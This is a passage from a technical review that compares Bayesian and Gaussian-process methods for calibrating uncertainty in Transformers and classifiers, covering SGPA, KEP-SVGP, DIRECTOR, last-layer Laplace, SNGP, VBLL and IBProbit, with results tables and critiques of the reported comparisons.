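| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | IMDB accuracy | IMDB ECE |
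|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.4% | 2.29 | 0.270 | 88.1% | 0.055 |
| Kernel attention | 78.1% | 1.34 | 0.208 | 88.2% | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 78.1% | 0.83 | 0.136 | 88.2% | 0.052 |
| Mean-field | 72.0% | 0.80 | 0.033 | 88.0% | 0.059 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.080 | 88.2% | 0.029 |
| Laplace, final layer | 77.5% | 0.72 | 0.071 | 88.2% | 0.191 |
| SNGP | 78.4% | 0.75 | 0.075 | 87.8% | 0.065 |
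| SGPA | 77.9% | 0.70 | 0.059 | 88.8% | 0.022 |
| Ensemble of kernel networks | 82.4% | 0.69 | 0.050 | – | – |
| Ensemble of SGPA networks | 81.7% | 0.57 | 0.018 | – | – |

Among the single networks, SGPA had the best NLL on CIFAR-10 and the best ECE on IMDB. Mean-field inference had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 but lost six points of accuracy. SGPA's lead over dropout was modest, and an ordinary ensemble matched its NLL and was more accurate.

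On CoLA, SGPA remained badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.208, compared with 0.264 for kernel attention and 0.211 for dropout. The final-layer Laplace approximation had an ECE of only 0.024 with similar accuracy, but it had the worst ECE on IMDB, so SGPA was more consistent.

The temperature-scaled networks did suspiciously badly. Guo and colleagues removed nearly all of their network's calibration error with the same number of held-out images. Here, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.136 on CIFAR-10, and on IMDB every figure was identical to the uncorrected network's, as would happen if the temperature had stayed at 1. A more thorough search for the temperature would probably have narrowed SGPA's lead.

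Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, shrank the differences further. SGPA's ECE on CIFAR-10 was then 0.009, compared with 0.012 for dropout, 0.033 for temperature scaling and 0.041 for uncorrected kernel attention. But softmax attention classified 89.0% of images correctly, compared with 84.8% for SGPA. Chen and Li did not report results for a temperature-scaled softmax network, which would have kept the higher accuracy.

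### Damaged and unfamiliar images

Chen and Li tested the networks trained without augmentation on images with added noise, blur and other damage. From the mildest to the most severe damage, SGPA's ECE rose from 0.089 to 0.256, kernel attention's from 0.251 to 0.436, dropout's from 0.119 to 0.283, and an ordinary ensemble's from 0.077 to 0.217. SGPA remained better calibrated than kernel attention and dropout, the other two single networks, but under the most severe damage its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 26 points on average. It classified 48.3% of those images correctly, compared with 53.5% for softmax attention.

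Chen and Li also tested whether they could use the entropy of the prediction to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and took unfamiliar images from three sources: the other CIFAR dataset, photographs of house numbers, and a small version of ImageNet. They ranked eight methods by AUROC on the six resulting tasks.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
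|---|---|
| Ensemble of SGPA networks | 1.3 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 1.7 |
| Laplace, final layer | 4.3 |
| SGPA | 4.5 |
| SNGP | 5.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.7 |
| Kernel attention | 6.2 |
| Mean-field | 7.0 |

An average rank doesn't show how far apart the methods are, but the order is still informative. Averaging several ordinary networks helped much more than giving one network a variance in every layer.

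SGPA was also slow on images. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 139 seconds, compared with 31 for the ordinary network, and a prediction with ten draws took about four times as long as one with dropout. Halving the number of global keys from 32 to 16 cut prediction time by 18% and left accuracy unchanged. On CoLA, where each head had only five global keys, training took 13% longer.

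### Separate queries and keys

A symmetric kernel forces any two tokens to be equally relevant to each other, but relevance in language is often unequal. For example, a pronoun depends on its noun more than the noun depends on the pronoun.

KEP-SVGP, which Yingyi Chen and colleagues published in 2024, allows queries and keys to differ. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, describe how it works. The matrix K_qk may be asymmetric, but K_qk K_qkᵀ and K_qkᵀ K_qk are always symmetric, so each can serve as the covariance of a Gaussian process. Take two tokens and the matrix

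K_qk = [1, 0.8; 0.2, 1]

The first token gives the second a weight of 0.8, and the second gives the first a weight of 0.2. The two products are [1.64, 1; 1, 1.04] and [1.04, 1; 1, 1.64]. The first compares tokens by how they attend to others, and the second by how others attend to them. KEP-SVGP adds or concatenates the outputs of the two processes. It keeps only the largest singular values of K_qk, which leaves a diagonal matrix that is easy to invert.

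*Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one Gaussian process for the queries and another for the keys. Both are derived from a shared hidden process by transforming its inputs with separate matrices, W_q and W_k. Up to a constant, the covariance between the query process at x and the key process at x′ is K(xW_q, x′W_k), which can change when x and x′ are exchanged. For example, if x is 1, x′ is 2, W_q is 1 and W_k is 2, an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 compares 1 with 4 and gives about 0.01. With x and x′ exchanged, it compares 2 with 2 and gives 1.

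The attention output is a prediction in two steps, first from the keys to the hidden process and then from the hidden process to the queries:

mean = K_qo (K_oo + σ²I)⁻¹ K_ok (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ z

Here o denotes the hidden process and z the observations, which the block computes from the values. Bui and colleagues also give a sparse version that avoids inverting a matrix as large as the input.

During training, each block passes its mean to the next layer instead of a random draw, and the loss penalizes outputs that are improbable under the two processes. Any gain in calibration may therefore come from the penalty's effect on the network rather than from averaging over draws.

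The next table gives averages over 19 types of damage to CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel attention, tied queries and keys | 59.9% | 2.59 | 0.292 |
| Kernel attention, untied | 60.3% | 2.88 | 0.304 |
| SGPA, as rerun by Bui and colleagues | 59.7% | 2.63 | 0.487 |
| Correlated processes | 58.6% | 1.52 | 0.192 |
| Correlated processes, sparse | 61.7% | 1.79 | 0.249 |

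Untying the queries and keys of plain kernel attention barely changed accuracy, so the symmetric kernel does not seem to have reduced accuracy much on this task. The correlated processes lowered both NLL and ECE considerably.

The figures for SGPA are questionable. Overconfidence alone could not produce SGPA's ECE of 0.487 at an error rate of 40.3%, and Chen and Li measured between 0.09 and 0.26 for their own network on the same kind of images. On CoLA, the sparse version of the correlated processes had an NLL of 2.25, compared with 0.84 for SGPA. In detecting unfamiliar images, the sparse version's average AUROC was within one point of SGPA's.

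### Longer inputs

Even with global keys, the cost of SGPA grows with the square of the number of tokens. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, reduce this to linear growth. They rely on the fact that many kernels are averages of cosines. If ω is a draw from a standard Gaussian, the average of cos(ωd) is exp(−d²/2), which is the RBF kernel at distance d. A few random frequencies ω therefore give an approximation:

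K(x, x′) ≈ φ(x)·φ(x′)

where φ(x) is a list of M scaled sines and cosines of x. With this substitution, the method inverts an M × M matrix instead of one with a row for every token. Since M is fixed in advance, doubling the length of the input only doubles the work. In timing tests on artificial inputs, SGPA became very slow beyond about 500 tokens. The published curve for SGPA at the greatest lengths is an extrapolation, because the method could no longer run there.

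The method has no global keys. It treats the input's own keys as the Gaussian process's training data and its values as noisy observations, so the variance measures how much a token stands out from the rest of its own image, not how far it is from the images the model was trained on. Each token's query coincides with its own key, so its variance can never exceed σ²/(1 + σ²). At σ² = 0.1, a token unlike all the others in the image has a variance of 0.09, while one of 64 identical tokens has a variance of 0.002. An unfamiliar image whose parts resemble one another could therefore get a low variance throughout.

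One of the paper's demonstrations fits this reading. When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of the 256 patches of a bird photograph, the variance rose mainly around those patches.

The training objective has no divergence term, because the method sets the approximate posterior over the frequencies equal to a learned prior. The objective measures only the expected fit to the data, so training can shrink the noise without penalty if that improves the fit.

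Mahfoozi and colleagues compared the methods on three image and three text datasets, using the same basic Transformer for each. They also tested a version with correlated processes. The table shows averages over the six datasets, calculated from their results.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 78.1% | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| With temperature scaling | 78.1% | 0.62 | 0.086 |
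| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 0.66 | 0.086 |
| SGPA | 77.0% | 0.70 | 0.077 |
| Random features | 81.0% | 0.60 | 0.073 |
| Random features, correlated | 80.1% | 0.66 | 0.078 |

Random features gave the best average on all three measures. Their largest benefit was a three-point gain in accuracy, which also lowers NLL. A single temperature achieved three quarters of their reduction in NLL without changing any answers. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts to sort by topic, the single temperature gave the best NLL of all, 1.22 compared with 1.32 for random features.

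On severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, random features had an ECE of 0.160 and an accuracy of 51.4%, while the ordinary Transformer had an ECE of 0.209 and an accuracy of 50.3%. This comparison leaves out temperature scaling.

### Pretrained networks

SGPA requires training a new network, because the weights of a softmax Transformer do not fit a symmetric kernel. Dao and colleagues designed DIRECTOR to start from an existing network.

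Dao and colleagues also argue that earlier methods disrupt the flow of uncertainty between layers, because each block has its own separately fitted Gaussian process and a feed-forward network without any distribution comes between one block and the next. The argument is only partly convincing, since a random draw passed through a fixed function is still random. Their measurements support a narrower complaint. In a KEP-SVGP network, features at later layers became less and less correlated with those at the first layer, while in DIRECTOR they stayed closely correlated.

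DIRECTOR first regroups the computation so that every block ends with attention and the feed-forward network belongs to the block after it. This changes nothing in the network's output, but each block now amounts to one Gaussian step:

p(Xₜ₋₁ | Xₜ) = N(mₜ(Xₜ), σₜ(Xₜ))

Here Xₜ is the set of token vectors with t blocks still to go. A smaller network then learns to imitate all the steps, taking the step number t as an extra input. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, likewise apply one network repeatedly to turn noise into a picture. The training loss has three parts, which match the means, match the spreads and keep the final answers correct. At prediction time, the smaller network replaces the blocks it has imitated.

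The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for vision Transformers with seven layers. The Brier score is again the sum over all classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 83.8% | 0.125 | 1.09 | 0.280 |
| With temperature scaling | 83.8% | 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.255 |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 0.019 | 0.71 | 0.340 |
| KEP-SVGP in the last layer | 84.5% | 0.109 | 0.82 | 0.258 |
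| KEP-SVGP in all layers | 82.7% | 0.070 | 0.59 | 0.259 |
| DIRECTOR, from the ordinary Transformer | 85.7% | 0.097 | 0.69 | 0.235 |
| DIRECTOR, from KEP-SVGP in all layers | 84.7% | 0.052 | 0.48 | 0.225 |
| Ensemble of ordinary Transformers | 87.2% | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.190 |

DIRECTOR improved every measure for both networks it started from. But for the ordinary Transformer, temperature scaling gave slightly better ECE and NLL than DIRECTOR, and DIRECTOR's better Brier score came with higher accuracy. The rise in accuracy suggests that part of the benefit comes from training a second, more compact network on the same labels. An ensemble of ordinary Transformers had better accuracy, ECE and Brier score than either version of DIRECTOR, but takes several times the computation.

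Dao and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to DIRECTOR. When DIRECTOR started from the ordinary Transformer, this lowered its ECE to 0.057, compared with 0.092 for the Transformer scaled with its own temperature. So the two corrections are complementary on CIFAR-10.

On two other datasets, temperature scaling alone matched or beat DIRECTOR's ECE. On IMDB, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.029 and DIRECTOR had 0.032, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling had 0.171 and DIRECTOR had 0.214. DIRECTOR had a somewhat better NLL on both datasets and higher accuracy, by 1.5 points on IMDB and 8 points on CIFAR-100.

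Two experiments used larger pretrained models. The first was a vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. DIRECTOR lowered its ECE from 0.180 to 0.016, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.2%. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the original model got only 2.1% of its answers wrong and so must have been mostly underconfident. A temperature below 1 might have corrected most of that underconfidence.

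The second model was Qwen-2.5 with 494 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify texts as positive or negative. Dao and colleagues replaced only its last three blocks, to save computation. ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.055 and NLL from 0.330 to 0.295, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. Of the models in these tests, this one is the most similar to a current language model, and its gain in calibration was small.

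### SGPA in other hands

The reruns of SGPA on CIFAR-10 differ from the original mainly in accuracy.

| Comparison | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SGPA | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Li, against kernel attention | 78.1% | 77.9% | 0.208 | 0.059 |
| Chen and Li, against softmax, with augmentation | 89.0% | 84.8% | 0.153 | 0.009 |
| Dao and colleagues | 83.8% | 75.6% | 0.125 | 0.019 |
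| Mahfoozi and colleagues | 71.5% | 66.5% | 0.065 | 0.025 |

The original result without a loss of accuracy used kernel attention as the baseline. Against softmax attention with augmentation, Chen and Li had already found a gap of four points. (The ECE of 0.153 for softmax in that comparison is higher than the network's error rate of 0.110, so it must include some underconfidence or a mistake in the calculation.)

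SGPA had a low ECE in the reruns, but its probabilities were not better overall. In the test by Mahfoozi and colleagues, its NLL was worse than the ordinary Transformer's (0.95 compared with 0.84). In the test by Dao and colleagues, SGPA had a better NLL than the uncorrected Transformer but not than the temperature-scaled one, and it had the worst Brier score of all the methods. Its confidence still varied between images in a way that helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary Transformer.

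On CIFAR-100, however, Dao and colleagues found SGPA about as accurate as the ordinary Transformer (52.8% against 52.9%), with an ECE of 0.103 instead of 0.307 and the lowest NLL of any single network they compared. On text, both groups found SGPA about as accurate as the ordinary Transformer or slightly more accurate, but its ECE was seldom much lower. On CoLA, for instance, Dao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.262 for SGPA and 0.264 for the ordinary Transformer.

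Both groups were comparing SGPA with their own methods, and may have put less effort into tuning it. SGPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varied widely between runs in the test by Dao and colleagues. Chen and Li started SGPA from a kernel network that they had already trained for 100 passes over the data, and a different starting point or training schedule might explain some of the gap.

The most damaging results for SGPA come from a rerun on unfamiliar images, where a Gaussian process ought to help most. Dao and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and measured how well uncertainty separated its images from those of other collections. For house numbers, SGPA's AUROC was 0.62 and the ordinary Transformer's was 0.87. For LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, they were 0.67 and 0.88. KEP-SVGP in all layers scored 0.77 on both. The published figures for the ordinary Transformer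 are identical to those for dropout, so one set may be a copying error, but the final-layer Laplace approximation also did far better than SGPA, at 0.89 and 0.91. These results contradict Chen and Li's ranking, in which SGPA beat kernel attention and dropout. One would expect them if the earlier layers map unfamiliar images close to the global keys.

Most of the networks in these studies are tiny by current standards. The main models of Dao and colleagues have 3 to 6 million parameters, and Chen and Li's IMDB network has a single attention layer. None of the four studies pretrained a Transformer with Gaussian process attention, and Chen and Li said they lacked the resources to do so. In all the tests, the models predict a label or, in one case, a number, rather than generate text. Chen and Li left models that write one token at a time to future work.

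## Bayesian treatment of the final layer

Sparse Gaussian process attention requires training a new network. Putting a distribution on only the final layer can leave an existing network unchanged, and needs only one pass per input. The network's final vector, φ, is called its features.

### Last-layer Laplace

The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the final layer, as Laplace-LoRA does for an adapter. It is not variational. With two classes, the layer has one weight vector, with trained value μ. The Gaussian is centred on μ and has covariance

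C = (H + I/s²)⁻¹

where H is the curvature of the total NLL on the training data and s is the standard deviation of the prior. The logit for an input then has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀCφ, and the averaged probability is approximately

p = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function. The denominator works as a temperature computed for each input. It is large when φ points in a direction that the training examples barely covered. It never changes the sign of m, so the predicted class stays the same.

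Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that this limits confidence far from the data. In a ReLU network, multiplying a distant input by δ multiplies its features by roughly δ. An ordinary network's logit then grows without limit, and its confidence approaches 1. With the Laplace approximation, m grows in proportion to δ and v to δ², so their ratio in the formula levels off at no more than

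‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C.

The Laplace approximation's cap on confidence can still be close to 1. Suppose a logit has a mean of 3, so an ordinary network's confidence is 0.95. If the logit's variance starts at 1, confidence under the Laplace approximation starts at 0.93 and rises to 0.99 as the features grow. If the variance starts at 9, confidence starts at 0.80 and rises only to 0.83. A wider posterior lowers the cap, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

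The experiments show the same trade-off. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network on two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on random noise multiplied by 100. Average confidence was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace. However, Laplace also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The noise test favoured Laplace because they had chosen the prior's width partly to make the network unsure about random noise.

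The benefit was small on real unfamiliar images. For a network trained on all ten classes, the AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar was 0.958 without correction, 0.961 with temperature scaling and 0.964 with the Laplace approximation. The theorem covers only two classes, and a network trained on handwritten digits still classified scaled noise with 99.9% confidence.

Most Transformers rescale the final vector before the output layer, which limits its length. In these models, the greater risk is an unfamiliar input that produces a vector of ordinary length.

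Last-layer Laplace requires little computation. On CIFAR-10, fitting took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 without it. Laplace approximations over all the layers took 100 to 151 seconds to make the same predictions.

### A Gaussian process on the features

The variance φᵀCφ reflects which directions the training features covered, not how far the input is from those features. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) uses that distance instead. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes the two changes SNGP makes to a network.

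One is to replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, approximated by D random cosines:

Φ = √(2a/D) · cos(Wφ + b)

W and b are random and stay fixed, and a sets the overall amount of uncertainty. The logit is β·Φ, and training fits β together with the rest of the network by minimising cross-entropy with weight decay. During the final pass over the data, SNGP accumulates the inverse covariance of β, which for two classes is

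C⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and τ comes from the prior. This is again a Laplace approximation. The variance ΦᵀCΦ takes about D² operations, or a million for 1,024 cosines, and goes into the same kind of formula as before.

The other change, spectral normalisation, is meant to keep distances between features meaningful. After each training step, it shrinks any weight matrix that stretches some vector by more than a chosen factor. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which computes a term from its input and adds it to that input. If the added term stretches distances by at most a factor r, with r below 1, each block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − r and 1 + r. This guarantee weakens over many blocks. With r = 0.5 and 12 blocks, a distance could shrink to 0.02% of its original size or grow 130-fold.

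A stricter limit would push each block towards copying its input. Liu and colleagues also point out that exact preservation is impossible when a network compresses its input, so they tune the limit on held-out data.

Results that Ye and colleagues collected for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 suggest that both changes are necessary. The last column shows how well each network separated familiar images from house numbers, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better).

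| Network | ECE | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.085 | 0.882 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.098 | 0.879 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.064 | 0.876 |
| SNGP | 0.025 | 0.923 |

Some of the gain in calibration may come from the parameter *a*, which Liu and colleagues fit on held-out data much like a temperature. Tuning *a* can't explain the better detection, because *a* hardly affects how the inputs rank.

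*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared a variant of SNGP with deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but lacks spectral normalisation. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual excess risk was 0.65 for the SNGP variant and 0.38 for deep kernel learning. Their output layers also differ, so spectral normalisation may not explain the whole gap.

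### Variational Bayesian last layers

Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL) learn the posterior by gradient descent, either together with the network or afterwards on frozen features. Each class k has a Gaussian over its weights, with mean wₖ and covariance Cₖ. The ELBO then requires the average of the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which has no exact formula. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with an upper bound. Leaving out an optional noise term, the loss for an example with correct answer y is

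−w_y·φ + log Σₖ exp(wₖ·φ + ½φᵀCₖφ)

plus the divergence from the prior divided by the number of training examples. Without the term ½φᵀCₖφ, this would be ordinary cross-entropy. The term penalises uncertainty in directions that training examples use, while the divergence keeps the other directions close to the prior.

Suppose the mean logits are 2, 1 and 0, the first answer is correct and each logit has a variance of 1. The formula gives a loss of 0.91, compared with 0.41 if the variances were zero. The true average loss is between these two values. VBLL therefore penalises variance more than the ELBO does, which probably makes its posterior too narrow.

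Training requires no sampling, although prediction averages over draws of the final layer.

Harrison and colleagues compared the three constructions on a Wide ResNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 1.048 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.761 |
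| VBLL, trained with the network | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| VBLL, added afterwards | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 0.831 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.145 | 0.031 | 0.762 |
| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.124 | 0.041 | 0.674 |

The Laplace approximation had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100. Its error rate on CIFAR-100 was only 19.6%, so its ECE there must include some underconfidence, probably because the posterior was too wide.

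SNGP was the most consistent of the three. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that it matches an ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs in about one forward pass. The results on the two datasets here partly support this, but the ensemble had a clearly better NLL on both. The comparison does not include temperature scaling.

### When the features overlap

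If a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, any final layer will give both inputs the same prediction and the same uncertainty. VBLL and last-layer Laplace do not prevent this feature overlap. SNGP is designed to prevent it by using spectral normalisation to limit the weight matrices. However, dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound even when those matrices are small, so SNGP cannot guarantee that a Transformer will give different inputs different features.

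LRFormer, the Transformer of Ye and colleagues, changes the attention formula itself. It scores token j for token i by

−α‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (‖Q‖ · max‖x‖)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key, ‖Q‖ is the overall size of the queries and max‖x‖ is the length of the longest token vector. Doubling every token vector multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four. Large tokens therefore no longer make attention switch abruptly. LRFormer can also use SNGP's output layer.

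Ye and colleagues call LRFormer's constraint bi-Lipschitz, but they prove only an upper limit on how fast the attention scores can change, which does not rule out overlap. Whether LRFormer reduces overlap has to be tested experimentally.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-100, LRFormer had higher accuracy than SNGP (85.2% against 79.9%) and lower ECE and NLL. Ye and colleagues copied the SNGP figures from earlier work on convolutional networks, so the architecture may explain much of the difference. They also say they used no models pretrained on extra datasets, yet they give a learning rate for pretraining LRFormer, so it is unclear how much data LRFormer was trained on.

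A fairer test used the same six-layer Transformer for every method. AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separated CIFAR images from house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.697 | 0.755 | 1.786 | 0.783 |
| With SNGP | 0.493 | 0.828 | 1.541 | 0.813 |
| LRFormer | 0.445 | 0.850 | 1.404 | 0.842 |

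LRFormer improved on SNGP throughout, although its AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues did not report ECE for this test or include temperature scaling.

The results depend on α. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.4% at α = 1, where attention is nearly uniform, 66.0% at α = 100 and 62.1% at α = 1,000. LRFormer can reuse ImageNet weights outside the attention layers, and starting from them raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.842 to 0.869 on CIFAR-100. Pretraining helped about as much as replacing SNGP with LRFormer, or more. This fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that feature overlap nearly disappeared in pretrained networks.

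### Large pretrained vision Transformers

A Bayesian final layer is therefore a natural fit for a pretrained Transformer with good features. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) tested Bayesian final layers on DINOv3, a family of large vision Transformers. It compared an ordinary final layer with temperature scaling, VBLL, and the paper's own variational method, IBProbit.

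IBProbit treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which allows it to update the posterior by formula instead of gradient descent. After each batch it adds a small variance q to every weight, then divides the class scores for an input by

√(1 + q‖φ‖² + φᵀCφ)

Marković and colleagues add q partly to keep the posterior from shrinking towards a single setting. With frozen features, a correct posterior should narrow as data accumulate. But IBProbit passes over the same images repeatedly and counts them each time, so q also compensates for this repeated counting. They choose its value by searching on held-out data.

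The table shows results for DINOv3-Huge. The first three rows and the two rows on house numbers use frozen features. The house-number rows give the share of house-number images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of familiar images. For the last two rows, Marković and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet.

| Test | Temperature scaling | VBLL | IBProbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
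| Car models, NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
| Pet breeds, NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| House numbers accepted, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| House numbers accepted, CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, NLL | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Four altered versions of ImageNet, NLL | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |

VBLL did not beat temperature scaling on NLL in any of the five tasks with frozen features, though it was slightly better on unfamiliar and altered images. IBProbit had the best NLL on all five tasks. Part of that lead comes from higher accuracy, which rescaling the scores can't produce. On the smallest DINOv3 model, IBProbit had a worse NLL than temperature scaling on three of the five tasks, although Marković and colleagues had tuned every method only on the largest model.

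All three methods were best at distinguishing familiar images from those in ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, early in fine-tuning. AUROC then fell by 0.059 for temperature scaling, 0.028 for VBLL and 0.073 for IBProbit. Even with a Bayesian final layer, the network grew more confident on unfamiliar images as it fitted the familiar ones more closely.

### Language models with a fixed set of answers

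Tests on language models are less extensive. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the original SNGP paper, tested the method with BERT on recognising what a chatbot user wants. SNGP was competitive with an ensemble at detecting requests outside the known categories, and it was about as fast as a single network.

Harrison and colleagues trained VBLL on the final vectors of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to classify film reviews using 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 training examples. With few examples, VBLL had clearly lower NLL and ECE than a small feed-forward classifier. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that VBLL can't properly represent uncertainty when data are sparse, because it applies Bayesian inference only to a linear step.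 The two claims are compatible, since VBLL can improve on an ordinary classifier and still miss much of the uncertainty.

*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) fine-tuned BERT with LoRA on multiple-choice questions and then fitted a Laplace approximation to the classification layer. The approximation improved calibration only modestly and made declining the least confident answers slightly more effective.

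These methods suit a task with a fixed set of classes and time for only one pass per input. They differ in the access and storage they need, where d is the number of features and K the number of classes:

| Method | Posterior | What it requires | Size of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Laplace | Features and labels of the training data | d² for two classes |
| SNGP | Laplace | Training the network with spectral normalisation | D² for two classes |
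| VBLL | Variational | Features and labels, or full training | K·d to K·d² |
| IBProbit | Variational | Features and labels, or full training | About d²/2, shared by all classes |

Someone who sees only a model's probabilities cannot apply a Bayesian final layer. Such a layer may also be unnecessary if the goal is only to set aside doubtful answers. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found that an ordinary single network was highly competitive for that purpose, but that ensembles were clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

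### Why open-ended text is harder

When a language model generates open-ended text, every token in its vocabulary is a class. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 features, VBLL would need 410 million variances, or 1.7 trillion numbers if each token had its own full covariance matrix. A single matrix shared by all tokens would need only about 8 million, so storage alone doesn't rule out the approach.

A bigger difficulty is that all the tokens of an answer share one uncertain final layer. Suppose two draws of that layer are equally likely, and one gives each token of a five-token answer a probability of 0.9 while the other gives each 0.5. Averaging the two probabilities of the whole answer gives 0.31, but averaging at each token and then multiplying gives 0.17. The model should therefore keep the same draw throughout an answer. For a text that already exists, one pass provides the features for every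 draw. But if the model generates a separate answer with each draw, the texts soon differ and each needs its own passes, which removes the speed advantage.

*TokUR* (2025) randomly changes weights inside the network to compute uncertainty for each token, then combines these uncertainties over the response. Even then, uncertainty about the next token may concern only the wording.

The final layer is also a poor place to look for gaps in a language model's knowledge. Each training token adds to the inverse covariance, so after pretraining on a very large corpus, the posterior would be extremely narrow in common feature directions. The earlier layers, which store most of the facts, would still have no distribution over their weights. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) instead fits Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's output from the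 previous layer's, and combines their uncertainties into one score. This score improved on the largest softmax probability as a measure of uncertainty, but the method is designed for structured output rather than free text.

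## Choosing a method and checking that it works

Most comparisons so far come from a method's own inventors, who also picked the datasets and the competing methods. In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues published the Bayesian Adaptation Gym to compare Bayesian adapters on more equal terms. Although they had developed ScalaBL, one of the competing methods, their main advice is that someone who mostly wants a calibrated classifier will probably find it easier to collect held-out examples and fit a temperature, which is a much simpler method.

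### Headroom

The benchmark covers nine methods: ordinary LoRA, LoRA with weight decay, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB and ScalaBL. Samplawski and colleagues applied them to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and to Qwen3-VL models, which also take images, with 2 to 8 billion. The sampling methods average ten draws, and the results are means over four random seeds. Each method used the settings from its original code, so some might do better with new tuning.

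The usual tests have little headroom, meaning that fine-tuning hardly improves the model. The table shows accuracy before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1,119 | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| WinoGrande, small | Which noun fills a blank | 640 | 51.1% | 76.0% |
| SLAKE | Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 1,681 | 78.9% | 89.2% |
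| Circuit Logic | Output of a logic circuit | 10,000 | 38.7% | 84.2% |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | Which formula produced a plotted curve | 10,000 | 67.3% | 96.6% |
| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 1,465 | 50.2% | 51.3% |

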